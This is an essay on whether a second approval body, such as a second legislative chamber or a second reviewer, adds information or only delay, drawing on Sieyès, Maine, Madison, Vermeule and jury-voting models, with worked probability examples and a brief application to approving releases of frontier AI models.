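# Whether a second approval body adds information or only delay

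## The claim that a second body is useless or harmful

A second approval body is a person, committee, chamber or agency whose consent a proposer seeks after a first body has approved the same proposal. In a legislature with two chambers, a bill that has passed one house goes to the other. In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each scan. A company that has built an artificial intelligence (AI) model may need approval from a board or a government, as well as from its own developers, before it releases the model. Many of these arrangements have a joint approval rule, under which a proposal goes ahead only if both bodies approve it.

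Either body can approve a proposal that should have failed (a wrongful approval) or refuse one that should have gone ahead (a wrongful refusal). People usually add a second body in the hope of fewer wrongful approvals, but it also takes time and money and causes some extra wrongful refusals. Political writers have argued since at least the eighteenth century over whether the benefit justifies these drawbacks, and their most quoted objection to a second body comes from the dispute over second chambers in parliaments.

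This objection is usually attributed to Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, a French clergyman and leading figure of the Revolution of 1789. The English jurist Henry Maine repeated it as a well-known epigram in *The Age of Progress*, an essay in his book *Popular Government* (1885). According to the epigram, a second chamber is "mischievous" if it dissents from the first and "superfluous" if it agrees.

### What Sieyès argued

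Maine gave no source for the line. It does not appear in the speech Sieyès made in the French National Assembly on 7 September 1789, as printed in the parliamentary archives (Sillery and Sieyès, *Reprise de la discussion sur l'organisation du pouvoir législatif et la sanction royale*). The deputies were then debating whether the legislature should have one chamber or two and whether the king should have a veto. Sieyès returned to the subject several times in later years and may have coined the phrase on another occasion, but his authorship of the wording remains unconfirmed.

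Most of Sieyès's speech attacks the royal veto. He said that law expresses the will of the governed, and that a power to block laws is in practice a power to make them, because ministers could get friendly deputies to propose the laws they liked and then strike down whatever the assembly passed against their wishes. He answered those who feared that the legislature might make mistakes by saying that the holder of a veto can make mistakes too. He thought the legislature less likely to err because it is numerous, elected and watched by the people, while the king is hereditary and irremovable and has ministers who know how to give him an interest of his own.

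Sieyès conceded that the legislature could act hastily or make mistakes, and that it needed some protection against this. He proposed dividing the single chamber into two or three sections that would debate the same question in separate rooms, so that one cause of error, or one seductive orator, could not sway them all. Condorcet, the mathematician and political writer, had proposed something similar. In present-day terms, Sieyès wanted to prevent correlated errors, meaning mistakes that two reviewers tend to make on the same cases. A section could also delay a law by putting off its debate, which gave the nation the useful part of a veto. If all three sections wanted to finish quickly, he thought this was strong proof ("une grande preuve") that the general interest required it.

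That last remark is hard to reconcile with the epigram, because agreement among separated groups is not superfluous if it is strong proof of anything.

Sieyès did reject a separate vote. Rubinelli (2019), in *Sieyès versus Bicameralism*, argues against the suggestion that his sections were a second chamber under another name, because Sieyès held that a law had to go through one vote and one count. In an assembly of 300 divided into three sections of 100, a bill with 249 supporters passes under a common count wherever they sit. If each section were a chamber with its own vote, the 51 opponents could block the bill by holding a majority in just one of them. Rubinelli finds that Sieyès opposed second chambers because he thought they were contrary to equality and failed to limit power, which was their purpose. He also feared that they would lead to legislative deadlocks that would benefit a despot.

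A speech Sieyès gave in July 1795 is closer in structure to the epigram. In the extracts in Tocqueville 21's *The Sieyèsian Case Against the US Senate* (2022), he compares two chambers of equal power to two horses pulling one carriage in opposite directions. If the chambers stay independent, they deadlock. If something brings them into line, and he expected political parties to do it, they no longer balance each other and the danger of despotism returns. The epigram treats a second chamber that agrees as useless, while the speech treats agreement as a sign that the safeguard has failed, because a single party now controls both houses.

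### Bentham's version and the American replies

Law & Liberty's *Blind Tradition?* reports that Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, thought a second chamber representing the same people as the first was "useless" at best, and at worst a complication that slowed or deterred necessary laws. That condition makes his complaint easier to test. He thought the Americans had copied their second chamber from Britain out of habit. Thomas Jefferson had a similar worry about the proposed senate of Virginia. Because the same electors would choose both houses, he thought the senate would be too like the house it was supposed to check, and he saw no use for a second chamber that did not bring in different interests or principles.

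James Wilson, a Pennsylvania lawyer and one of the framers of the US Constitution, defended the kind of second chamber that Bentham thought hopeless, one that draws its authority from the same source as the first. Pennsylvania had a single chamber until 1790, and Wilson led the campaign against it. Law & Liberty's *US State Constitutions and the American Contribution to the Theory of Bicameralism* quotes his claim that two such houses still provide a "double source of information, precision, and sagacity". Two groups that deliberate separately start from different first thoughts, reach different conclusions, and can then compare them. Businesses sometimes set two teams to work on one problem for the same reason. Wilson wanted a second search for mistakes, and he wanted to keep opposed interests out of the two chambers because he expected them to cause constant fights. Jefferson was defending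 a different institution, in which the second chamber's purpose was to represent a second, opposed set of interests.

Law & Liberty points out that Wilson's case has a gap, because each chamber may leave the hard work to the other. This is the reliance effect, in which either body works less carefully because it counts on the other, so two bodies are better than one only if both still do careful work. Economists would class the effect as a form of moral hazard.

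James Madison's defence of the US Senate, in the *Federalist* essays of 1787–88, does not meet Bentham's condition, because Madison's two chambers were meant to differ in constituents, time horizon and temperament. In *Federalist* 62 he explained that a law would need the agreement of a majority of the people and then of a majority of the states. In *Federalist* 63 (reproduced by CSAC, a documentary archive at the University of Wisconsin), he argued that some policies take years to show results, and that voters cannot work out how much each annual assembly contributed to them. His remedy was an additional body that would last long enough to answer for such policies. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2011), in *Second Opinions and Institutional Design*, quotes another passage of the same essay, where Madison hoped the Senate would defend the people against their own "temporary errors and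 delusions".

Joseph Story, the Supreme Court justice and commentator on the Constitution, recalled that early advocates of two chambers had to overcome prejudice stirred up by the British example. One of the better arguments for their side comes from the political scientists George Tsebelis and Jeannette Money, whom Vermeule cites. They hold that a second chamber, even one that is neither wise nor different from the first, encourages lawmakers to take more care in the first place. This is the deterrent effect (in medicine, the sentinel effect), in which the first body works more carefully because it expects a check. If it operates, a second body that has rejected nothing in ten years may still have been very useful, because bad proposals never reached it. But a rubber stamp would have the same record, and its defenders could make the same argument, so the argument needs evidence from how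 the first body works.

### The dilemma, premise by premise

The epigram compresses an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The second body either agrees with the first or disagrees.
2. If it agrees, the outcome is the same as it would have been anyway, so consulting the second body gained nothing.
3. If it disagrees, it stops a proposal that ought to have gone ahead, so consulting it did harm.
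4. Therefore consulting a second body never does any good.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so it can be false only if a premise is false. Premise 1 is a little crude, because a second body can also ask questions, attach conditions or send a proposal back with amendments, which may improve the proposal. The discussion below nevertheless assumes that the second body can only answer yes or no.

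A second approval can add information without changing the outcome, which Premise 2 overlooks when it moves from "the outcome was the same" to "nothing was gained". Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 proposals arrive, half of them sound, and a reviewer approves 90 per cent of the sound ones and 30 per cent of the unsound ones. Of the 120 approved proposals, 90 are sound, so an approved proposal has a 75 per cent chance of being sound. A second reviewer of the same quality, whose mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's, then looks at those 120 and approves 81 of the 90 sound proposals and 9 of the 30 unsound ones. A proposal with both approvals has a 90 per cent chance of being sound. The second approval did not change the outcome for those 90 proposals, but it gave everyone better grounds for relying on them. If the second reviewer had simply copied the first, the chance would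 have stayed at 75 per cent.

Vermeule makes the same point about governments. Citizens usually cannot check for themselves whether a policy is right, but they can be more confident that it is if branches with unrelated or opposing biases both back it. He notes that this confidence need not be comforting, since a patient whose two doctors agree that an illness is fatal is more certain but no happier. One might add that confidence is useful only if somebody acts on it, for example by committing more money or watching a policy less closely.

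Premise 2 also relies on hindsight. Whoever sets up a second body must decide before knowing which proposals it will accept. Similarly, a building owner is right to order an inspection if there is a fair chance that it will find a fault, even if it finds none and changes nothing about the building.

Maine saw that agreement carries weight, but he overstated the point. He argued that even a very bad second chamber's agreement adds to the presumption that the first was right, and that almost any second chamber is better than none. The copying reviewer in the example is a counterexample to the first claim. The second claim ignores the delay a chamber may cause and the good bills it may block. Maine was defending the House of Lords at the time, which may explain the overstatement. His claim that the security comes from agreement after a full examination of the measure is easier to defend.

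Maine's criticism of premise 3 is much better. He compared the epigram to the Caliph Omar's reply, according to legend, when asked what to do with the books of the library of Alexandria. Omar said that the books should be burned, because they were impious if they differed from the Koran and useless if they agreed with it. Maine observed that both arguments assume that one particular utterance is divine. A second source has nothing to add if that is true, but without that assumption some dissents will be corrections. In the invented example, the second reviewer rejects 30 proposals that the first had passed, of which 21 are unsound, so the dissent is mischievous in the other nine cases.

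A defender of premise 3 could make a weaker claim than infallibility, as Sieyès in effect did when he argued that the legislature was much less likely to err than the king. But greater accuracy in the first body is not enough to make a second one useless. Vermeule explains that a second opinion can improve a decision even when it is less accurate than the first, provided that the two tend to err on different cases. He adds that the benefit shrinks as the first decision maker gets better. At the limit, where the first body never errs, the benefit disappears and the dilemma holds.

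The other fallback is to deny that the first body is making a judgment at all. If a law expresses what the people want, the assembly has no fact to get wrong, and a second chamber that rejects the law corrects no error but puts its own will in place of the people's. This seems to be Sieyès's strongest available argument, and it fits his definition of law. But Maine quotes Rousseau's remark that the people always want the good but do not always see it. If voters can be mistaken about what will bring about the things they want, there is room for a second opinion on the means, if not on the ends.

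None of this shows that a given second body does more good than harm. Whether stopping 21 bad proposals makes up for nine wrongful refusals depends on what the proposals were. Disagreement between the two bodies can also do harm in itself. Vermeule notes that when one chamber passes a bill and the other votes it down, the public may be more discontented than if a single chamber had rejected it.

The old objection is partly right. A second body adds only delay and expense if it always follows the first, learns nothing the first did not know, and has no effect on how carefully anyone works. A senate controlled by the party that runs the lower house might fit this description, as might a committee that reads only the first committee's summary. We would have to observe a particular body to know whether it fits.

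### Kinds of second opinion

"Second opinion" covers many arrangements, and an argument that works for one may fail for another. Vermeule draws several distinctions among them, a few of which matter in any case of double approval.

The most important distinction is between binding and advisory review. A binding reviewer can stop the proposal, while an advisory one can only give an opinion. American statutes often require an agency to consult another body before it acts, but they seldom require it to follow that body's recommendation, although the agency may have to record its reasons for refusing. Sieyès made the same distinction in 1789, when he said that the legislature could listen to the executive's advice, but that advice is different from a will. Binding review also needs a default rule for when the two bodies disagree or the second does not answer in time. The usual default is that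 nothing changes, but other defaults are possible.

A second body may review all of a decision or only part of it. A court examining a statute considers whether it is lawful, not whether it is wise, and a heart specialist may have no view on the patient's kidneys. Agreement from a partial reviewer supports only the part they reviewed, which is easy to forget when both approvals appear side by side on the same form.

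Some procedures consult one body twice. Several constitutions, including those of Italy and Denmark, require the legislature to pass certain measures in two successive sessions, sometimes with an election in between. The benefit has to come from the passage of time or from new members, because the institution is the same. Other procedures add a new reviewer. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president on the law, has an unwritten rule that after one deputy drafts an opinion, a second deputy who has not worked on the matter reads it.

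A second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's conclusion can learn from it, but can also just copy it. Blinded review, in which the second reviewer cannot see that conclusion, prevents copying but gives up some of the learning.

Wilson and Jefferson disagreed about whether the two bodies pool judgments about a shared goal or bargain over different ones. Vermeule confines his analysis to shared goals, but allows that two-chamber legislatures are often better understood as a bargain between groups. Real bodies do both. Where interests differ, the second body may reject a proposal that has no mistake in it, because it stands to lose by it. But its approval can then be more informative than usual, because it had reason to object and still didn't after examining the proposal.

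### Decisions that are hard to take back

Vermeule considers only second opinions that arrive before anything has changed, and leaves out appeals, repeals and other ways of undoing a decision afterwards. The two are partly substitutes, so a second opinion beforehand has less to offer when a mistake is easy to reverse. Sieyès ended his case against the veto with this point. If an error did slip into a law, he said, he would rather let the legislature correct it in a later session than fit a foreign part into the machine. Maine used the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion about constitutions, because he thought mistakes in ordinary law reform are fairly easy to correct but a mistaken change to a constitution is practically permanent.

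Releases of advanced AI can fall on either side of that line. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time of its release. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer needs to run it. If the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access over the internet, it can restrict or withdraw the model when something goes wrong, although it cannot undo what people have already done with the model's answers or recover the software and documents they made with its help. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, copy them, and train the model further to remove its safeguards. Neither the developer nor a government can then recall those copies, and the same is true if a thief takes weights that the developer meant to keep private. Sieyès's fallback of correcting the error next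 session is therefore partly available for a model that stays on its developer's machines, but hardly available for one whose weights have been published.

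## How requiring two approvals changes the errors made

A mistaken release does more harm when nobody can reverse it, but the case for a second approval body also depends on how many mistaken releases it prevents and how many good proposals it stops. If the two bodies err independently, multiplying probabilities gives both numbers.

### Two independent approvals

Two bodies are independent here if, among safe proposals, the first body's verdict does not help predict the second's, and the same holds among unsafe proposals. If each body approves a safe proposal with probability *p* and an unsafe one with probability *q*, the probabilities that both approve are *p*² and *q*², respectively. These are smaller than *p* and *q*, so requiring both approvals reduces wrongful approvals and increases wrongful refusals, as long as both bodies keep the standards they would apply alone.

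In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 proposals are unsafe, and each body approves 90 per cent of the safe proposals it reviews and 20 per cent of the unsafe ones. One body alone approves 810 safe proposals and 20 unsafe ones. A second body, reviewing those 830 at the same rates, approves 729 of the safe proposals and 4 of the unsafe ones. Requiring both approvals therefore reduces wrongful approvals from 20 to 4 but increases wrongful refusals from 90 to 171.

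The second body has refused 97 proposals that the first had passed. Of these, 81 were safe and 16 were unsafe, so about five in six of these refusals were mistakes. The second body may still be worth having, because a wrongful approval may do more harm than a wrongful refusal. If it does *C* times as much harm, the second body prevents harm equal to 16 × *C* wrongful refusals and causes 81. It therefore does more good than harm only if *C* is more than 81/16, or about five, and counting the delay would raise that threshold. The ratio is probably that high for a regulator of dams, but is unlikely to be for a committee that rules on garden sheds.

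Even when reviewers are equally accurate, the break-even ratio depends heavily on how common unsafe proposals are. It equals the number of safe proposals per unsafe one, multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*) and divided by *q*(1 − *q*), which here is 9 × 0.09/0.16, or about 5. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals were unsafe, the ratio would be about 56. If half were unsafe, it would be about 0.56, and the second body could be worthwhile even if wrongful refusals were somewhat worse than wrongful approvals.

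A third body would stop far fewer unsafe proposals than the second, because only 4 of the 733 proposals with two approvals are unsafe. If it were of the same quality, it would stop about 3 of them along with 73 safe ones, which is worthwhile only if *C* is above about 23. Vermeule cites Confucius, who said of an official who thought three times before acting that twice was enough.

The second body does not have to resemble the first. One that refuses only on strong grounds might stop 1 per cent of safe proposals and 30 per cent of unsafe ones. It would then stop 6 of the 20 unsafe proposals and only 8 safe ones, so adding it is worthwhile when *C* is above 1.35, and it does better than the stricter second body when *C* is below about 7. Nearly everything that reaches a second body is safe, so even a low rate of false alarms blocks many good proposals.

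### A stricter body or a better informed one

The first body could also cut its wrongful approvals from 20 to 4 by itself, by setting a stricter standard. To work out how many more safe proposals it would then reject, we need a model of how it decides. Suppose it gives every proposal a safety score and approves those above a bar. The scores are noisy. They follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for unsafe proposals and 2.12 for safe ones. With the bar at 0.84, the body approves 20 per cent of unsafe proposals. It also approves 90 per cent of safe ones, because the bar is 1.28 below their average. These are the approval rates in the example.

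To let through only 4 unsafe proposals using the same evidence, the single body must raise its threshold to 1.75. That is 0.37 below the average safe score, so only about 64.5 per cent of safe proposals pass, or about 580. The two bodies also let through 4 unsafe proposals but passed 729 safe ones. They did better because the second body's fresh assessment of each proposal added information that the stricter single body lacked.

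If a single body receives both scores and averages them, the mean score stays at 0 for unsafe proposals and 2.12 for safe ones, but the standard deviation falls by a factor of √2, from 1 to 0.71. The bar that lets through 4 unsafe proposals is now 1.75 × 0.71, or 1.24. This is 1.25 standard deviations below the mean safe score, so 89.5 per cent of safe proposals pass, or about 805.

| Arrangement | Bar | Safe proposals approved, of 900 | Unsafe proposals approved, of 100 |
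|---|---|---|---|
| One body | 0.84 | 810 | 20 |
| Two bodies, both must approve | 0.84 each | 729 | 4 |
| One stricter body, same evidence | 1.75 | about 580 | 4 |
| One body that averages two scores | 1.24 | about 805 | 4 |

The joint approval rule rejects about 76 more safe proposals than pooling does, because a yes or no leaves out how sure each body was. A proposal that scores 3.0 with one body and 0.8 with the other fails under the joint approval rule, although its average of 1.9 is well above the pooled bar. But a proposal that scores 0.9 with both bodies passes, although neither found it convincing. In this example, requiring a second approval captures about two thirds of the improvement that fresh evidence could add beyond that from a stricter standard alone.

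Experts can average their estimates even when the decision itself cannot be divided. Vermeule doubts that averaging is much use for such "lumpy" decisions. He argues that it suits a forecast of economic growth, but that if two experts disagree over which patient would benefit more from a donated organ, nobody can sensibly give each patient half. However, each expert can estimate how many years of life each patient would gain, and the hospital can average the estimates and give the whole organ to the patient with the higher average. The same method works for deciding whether to release a product. Testa's *Bicameralism*, a survey of research on two-chamber legislatures, describes a model by Rogers in which two chambers make independent assessments, then exchange information while they reconcile their bills. In the model, this produces better policy than a single chamber does.

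Pooling works only if the scores are comparable, both reviewers report them honestly, and whoever combines them takes the second reviewer's score seriously. A veto works even when the first body would have ignored the second body's memo, which may be a good reason to accept some waste.

### A larger majority in one assembly

Condorcet, counted among the critics of two chambers in the debates of 1789, preferred to guard against bad laws by requiring a larger majority in a single assembly. How well this replaces a second chamber depends on what that chamber would have added. If its members would be new people who examine the bill for themselves, the larger majority resembles the stricter body in the table, because it makes approval harder without adding evidence.

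But suppose the number of legislators is fixed, and they can sit in either one chamber or two. Ten legislators vote on the 1,000 proposals, and each independently approves 80 per cent of the safe ones and 40 per cent of the unsafe ones. In two chambers of five, with a majority needed in each, they pass about 799 safe proposals and 10 unsafe ones. Under Condorcet's rule, with one assembly and seven votes out of ten needed, they pass about 791 safe proposals and 5 unsafe ones.

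A single body of ten members does better than two chambers of five because the two-chamber rule depends on where the supporters sit. A proposal with three supporters in each chamber passes with six votes, while a proposal with five in one chamber and two in the other fails with seven. If every vote is equally good evidence, the proposal with seven votes has the stronger case. Sieyès objected to separate votes on similar grounds. But his fear of the seductive orator counts against Condorcet's case for a single body, because ten people in one room may not vote independently.

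The comparison also changes if the legislators want different things. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock considered that case in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), and *Towards a theory of bicameralism* (Grofman, Brunell and Feld, 2011) restates their neglected chapter on two chambers with some algebra. In a single chamber elected by districts, control takes only a bare majority of voters in a bare majority of districts, or about a quarter of all voters. A determined minority of that size could get its way by trading votes on matters it cared about more than others did. If a second chamber has unrelated districts, the minority needs a quarter of the voters for each chamber, less the overlap, which is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16, or 7/16 of all voters. The second chamber therefore acts much like a larger majority requirement. Buchanan and Tullock thought it could have this effect with less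 bargaining than a larger majority requirement in one house, but, like Bentham, they saw little excuse for two houses that represent the same voters.

Vermeule compares two ways to stop a bare majority of the US Supreme Court from settling the law in one vote. He suggests that a ruling should bind later cases only after the Court has reached the same result twice, in different annual terms. He notes that Mexico's Supreme Court had to decide a point five times without contradiction before its rulings bound later cases. The alternative is to require six of the nine justices to agree, but they would all vote on the same day, after hearing the same arguments. Vermeule's rule allows time for published objections and new justices, but it leaves the law unsettled for longer.

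Testa lists the legal scholar Saul Levmore, who wrote "Bicameralism: When Are Two Decisions Better than One?" (1992), among the writers who see two chambers as a source of stability. These writers are concerned with choices among three or more options. One majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so some majority wants to replace whatever the assembly adopts. An assembly can stop the cycle by dropping each option that loses a vote, but then whoever sets the order of the votes has great influence over the result. A second chamber can break the cycle without such a rule, because a replacement needs a majority in both chambers, and the two may not cycle in the same direction. According to Testa, the drawback is that the existing policy may survive when better ones are available. This argument does not apply to a choice between approving and refusing a single proposal,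 because no cycle can arise there.

### Both must approve, or either may

People who set up a second body usually assume it should have a veto. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one unit can take a project on, so a proposer refused by one unit can try another.

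In a polyarchy, where either body can approve a proposal alone, a safe proposal fails only if both bodies refuse it. In the example, this happens 1 per cent of the time, so 891 safe proposals pass. An unsafe proposal fails 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so 36 pass. Compared with one body, a polyarchy passes 81 more safe proposals and 16 more unsafe ones, while requiring both approvals passes 81 fewer safe proposals and 16 fewer unsafe ones. If a wrongful approval does more than about five times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, both bodies should have to agree. If it does less, either should be able to approve alone. As long as the second opinion adds no delay or expense and the standards stay fixed, a single body is never better than both alternatives.

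In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weigh the gain from more evaluation against its cost to work out the best size for each kind of organisation. Under the joint approval rule, the second body has to examine the 830 proposals that the first approved, whereas in the polyarchy it examines only the 170 that the first refused.

The more bodies a polyarchy has, the more likely it is to approve an unsafe proposal. If a proposer could take an unsafe proposal to ten such bodies in turn, at least one would approve it 89 per cent of the time. In Vermeule's legal example, one accident injures hundreds of people, and each can sue the same defendant on the same legal theory. A loss for one does not bind the next, so unless a court combines the claims, some court will almost certainly find the defendant liable eventually.

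### Voters who ask when their vote matters

So far, each body has applied the standard it would use if it were deciding alone, but a thoughtful body might be less strict. Under a joint approval rule, its decision matters only for proposals that the other body approves, so it should consider only those. In the example, 10 per cent of all proposals are unsafe, but only 2.4 per cent of those approved by one body are. Doubts that would justify a refusal by a body acting alone may therefore not justify one here.

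*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) applies this reasoning to juries that must be unanimous to convict. In its model, the unanimity rule can lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and a larger jury may even convict more innocent people. Most people instead expect unanimity to protect innocent defendants while letting more guilty ones go.

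Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, and each of twelve jurors forms a private impression that is right 80 per cent of the time. The jurors want to convict only if guilt is at least 90 per cent likely. They vote without talking, and the defendant is acquitted unless all twelve vote guilty. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent knows that her vote matters only if the other eleven have voted guilty. If those eleven voted according to their impressions, the odds of guilt are about a million to one even after counting hers, so she should vote guilty too. But if every juror reasons this way, they all vote guilty regardless of their impressions. The other eleven votes then carry no information, and she should follow her own impression after all.

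The model's equilibrium lies between these extremes, with jurors who have an impression of innocence voting guilty about 58 per cent of the time. Each juror then has a 66 per cent chance of voting to convict an innocent defendant, and the chance that all twelve do so is about 0.7 per cent. A guilty defendant goes free 65 per cent of the time. Both errors would be less common if seven votes out of twelve were enough to convict. Jurors would then have no reason to depart from honest voting, and about 0.4 per cent of innocent defendants would be convicted and about 2 per cent of guilty defendants would go free.

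Approval by two bodies is like conviction by a unanimous jury, because both need everyone's consent. But with only two bodies, the effect is milder and not obviously bad. Among proposals that score exactly 0.84, safe ones outnumber unsafe ones by about 5.6 to 1, so a bar of 0.84 is right for a lone body that considers a wrongful approval 5.6 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If two bodies with those priorities both allow for the other's veto, each lowers its bar to about 0.37. Together they then pass roughly 829 safe proposals and 13 unsafe ones. That is about three times the 4 unsafe proposals they pass if both keep the bar at 0.84, much as Feddersen and Pesendorfer would warn. But the two adjusted bodies still make fewer errors of both kinds than one body alone, which passed 810 safe proposals and 20 unsafe ones.

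*A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998), which also uses continuous scores and a bar, shows more generally that when voters share the same goal, this kind of strategic voting is the best they can do under the rule they have, provided that they all follow the same strategy and cannot talk to each other. The waste comes from the rule, since a single body with the same priorities and both scores would pass about 856 safe proposals and 9 unsafe ones.

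The adjustment is safe only if each body understands what the other is doing. If the first body lowers its threshold to 0.37 because it believes the second is checking properly, but the second approves everything it receives, 35 unsafe proposals are approved, compared with 20 if there were no second body.

### Replies to the jury result

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 1997) argues that the model leaves out two features of real juries, one of which is the mistrial. In many courts a jury has to be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and a split jury produces neither verdict. A juror's vote then matters both when the other eleven want to convict and when the other eleven want to acquit, so she can no longer assume that if her vote matters, the others must all think the defendant guilty. Coughlan found general conditions under which honest voting is stable when mistrials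 are possible. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

This reply applies to double approval only where a disagreement leads to something other than refusal. A rule that sends a disputed proposal back for new tests and another vote works somewhat like a mistrial. Under most joint approval rules, however, a single refusal is enough to reject the proposal, so the original problem remains.

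Coughlan also points out that jurors talk. If they hold a non-binding straw vote first and all want the same thing, they have no reason to misreport their impressions. Everyone then knows the count, and they can vote together on the pooled evidence. Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, show that discussion before the vote makes a wide range of voting rules equivalent in the outcomes they can produce. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) had laboratory groups decide by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Without discussion, the rules led to significantly different results, broadly as theory predicts. Discussion greatly reduced the differences and made decisions more efficient under every rule.

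Participants in another experiment did vote strategically. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) describes groups of three or six who faced a jury-like choice, with or without discussion. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory explained these individual votes well but was less successful with the groups' decisions, and whether unanimity is a bad rule depends on those decisions.

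A straw vote reveals everything the jurors know if each has only a simple impression of guilt or innocence. But Duggan and Martinelli point out that opinions formed over a whole trial vary by degree, which one show of hands cannot convey. This is an argument for two approval bodies to exchange test results and reasons, not just provisional verdicts.

A more serious limit is that the two bodies may not share what they know. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* proves that, under unanimity, members can be expected to share all their information only if everyone knows that they all have the same preferences. If the first body is keener on approval than the second, it has a reason to keep quiet about a worrying test result, because the second might use its veto. Feddersen made a similar point when he told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity "doesn't promote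 discussion as well as some people have thought". The veto is most attractive when the two bodies distrust each other, which is also when it gives them a reason to withhold evidence.

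## When the second reviewer shares the first one's blind spots

Two bodies that share all their evidence can still approve the same unsafe proposal if neither notices what is wrong with it. We left this out of the calculations so far by assuming that the bodies err independently. To drop that assumption, we need the correlation *r* between their decisions on proposals of one kind, safe or unsafe. If *r* is 0, the bodies are independent, and if *r* is 1, they always decide alike.

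### What correlation does to the example

If two equally good bodies each approve proposals of one kind with probability *p*, and their decisions have correlation *r*, the probability that both approve is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). This is the same probability as if the second body copied the first in a fraction *r* of cases and decided independently in the rest. Both would then approve with probability *p* in the copied cases and *p*² in the others, giving a weighted average of *rp* + (1 − *r*)*p*², which rearranges to the formula above. The formula does not require actual copying, although a reviewer who can see the first decision sometimes does copy it.

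In the example, 900 of 1,000 proposals are safe, and each body approves 90 per cent of safe proposals and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. If the two bodies' decisions have a correlation of *r* = 0.5 for both kinds of proposal, both bodies approve 12 of the 100 unsafe proposals (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12) and about 770 of the safe ones. The second body then stops 8 unsafe proposals that the first approved, compared with 16 if their decisions were independent, and about 40 safe ones, compared with 81.

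The benefit and the extra refusals have both halved, so the break-even ratio is still about five if delay does no harm. But the second body still has to examine all 830 proposals that the first one passed. Suppose a wrongful approval does ten times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. An independent second body then prevents harm worth 160 wrongful refusals and causes 81, a net gain of 79, while the correlated one has a net gain of about 40. If delaying a proposal does a twentieth as much harm as wrongly refusing it, the delays do as much harm as about 42 wrongful refusals, so only the independent body is worth having. At *r* = 1 the second body changes no outcomes and only adds delay.

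The correlation can also differ between safe and unsafe proposals. The last column of the table gives the break-even ratio for each case, excluding delay.

| *r* on unsafe proposals | *r* on safe proposals | Unsafe proposals the second body stops, of 20 | Safe proposals it stops, of 810 | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 81 | about 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | about 40 | about 5 |
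| 0.8 | 0 | about 3 | 81 | about 25 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 16 | about 16 | about 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

The third row is the worst for preventing wrongful approvals. It could arise if both bodies rely on the same standard test for danger but have unrelated worries about harmless proposals. Any danger the test misses gets past both bodies, so the second is nearly useless as a safeguard. The fourth row is the reverse, with two bodies that look for danger in different ways but have the same idea of what a harmless proposal looks like. The second body then rejects few harmless proposals that the first would have approved.

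### Where shared mistakes come from

Reviewers who never confer can make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence. Suppose both bodies read the same laboratory report, and the laboratory's test cannot detect a flaw that 10 of the 100 unsafe proposals have. Both bodies approve all 10. They judge the other 90 independently, and each approves one in nine of them. Each body alone approves 20 unsafe proposals, as before, but together they approve about 11, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. A third body with the same report would probably reject the eleventh but approve the other 10, so a second laboratory would be a better use of the money. Outside reviewers of an AI model have the same problem if they rely on the developer's own tests.

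Shared training and methods can have a similar effect. Two engineers who learned from the same textbook may forget the same kind of load, and two economists who use the same data set inherit its gaps. Vermeule notes that averaging several people's estimates can remove their systematic biases as well as their random errors, but only if the biases are uncorrelated.

A person's second judgment is presumably even closer to their first than a colleague's would be, but waiting between the two can help. Vermeule cites research in which people estimated the same quantity twice, and averaging their two answers improved accuracy, especially after a long gap. The researchers suspect that the first answer influences the second less as time passes. This gives some support to constitutions that require a legislature to pass the same measure in two separate sessions.

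### A weaker reviewer who makes different mistakes

Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, if voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, and err independently, a majority of them becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Ladha (1991), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, showed that this still holds when voters' errors are correlated, if the average correlation is low enough. An additional reviewer who is less able but makes different errors from the first can therefore help more than an able one who makes the same errors.

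The third row of the table illustrates this. The second body is as good as the first but shares most of its oversights, and it stops about 3 unsafe proposals and 81 safe ones. Suppose we replace it with a worse body that approves 90 per cent of safe proposals and 50 per cent of unsafe ones, but whose errors are independent of the first body's. Deciding alone, the new body would approve 50 unsafe proposals, compared with 20 for the body it replaces. As a second reviewer, it stops 10 of the 20 unsafe proposals that reach it and also stops 81 safe ones, as before.

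However, Ladha's point is about reviewers who know something, even if they know less, so being different is not enough. A body that refused a tenth of all proposals at random would also be independent of the first, but it would stop 2 unsafe proposals and 81 safe ones, a worse result than that of the able body that shares the first one's oversights.

The same reasoning limits how many reviewers are worth consulting. If equally good people average their estimates, and every pair's errors are equally correlated, two people achieve half of the reduction in squared error that an unlimited crowd could achieve, three achieve two thirds, and six achieve five sixths. The correlation determines the size of the whole reduction but doesn't affect these fractions. Yaniv (2004), in *The Benefit of Additional Opinions*, similarly concluded from research on estimation tasks that three to six opinions capture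 most of the gain, and that the gain shrinks as the opinions become more correlated.

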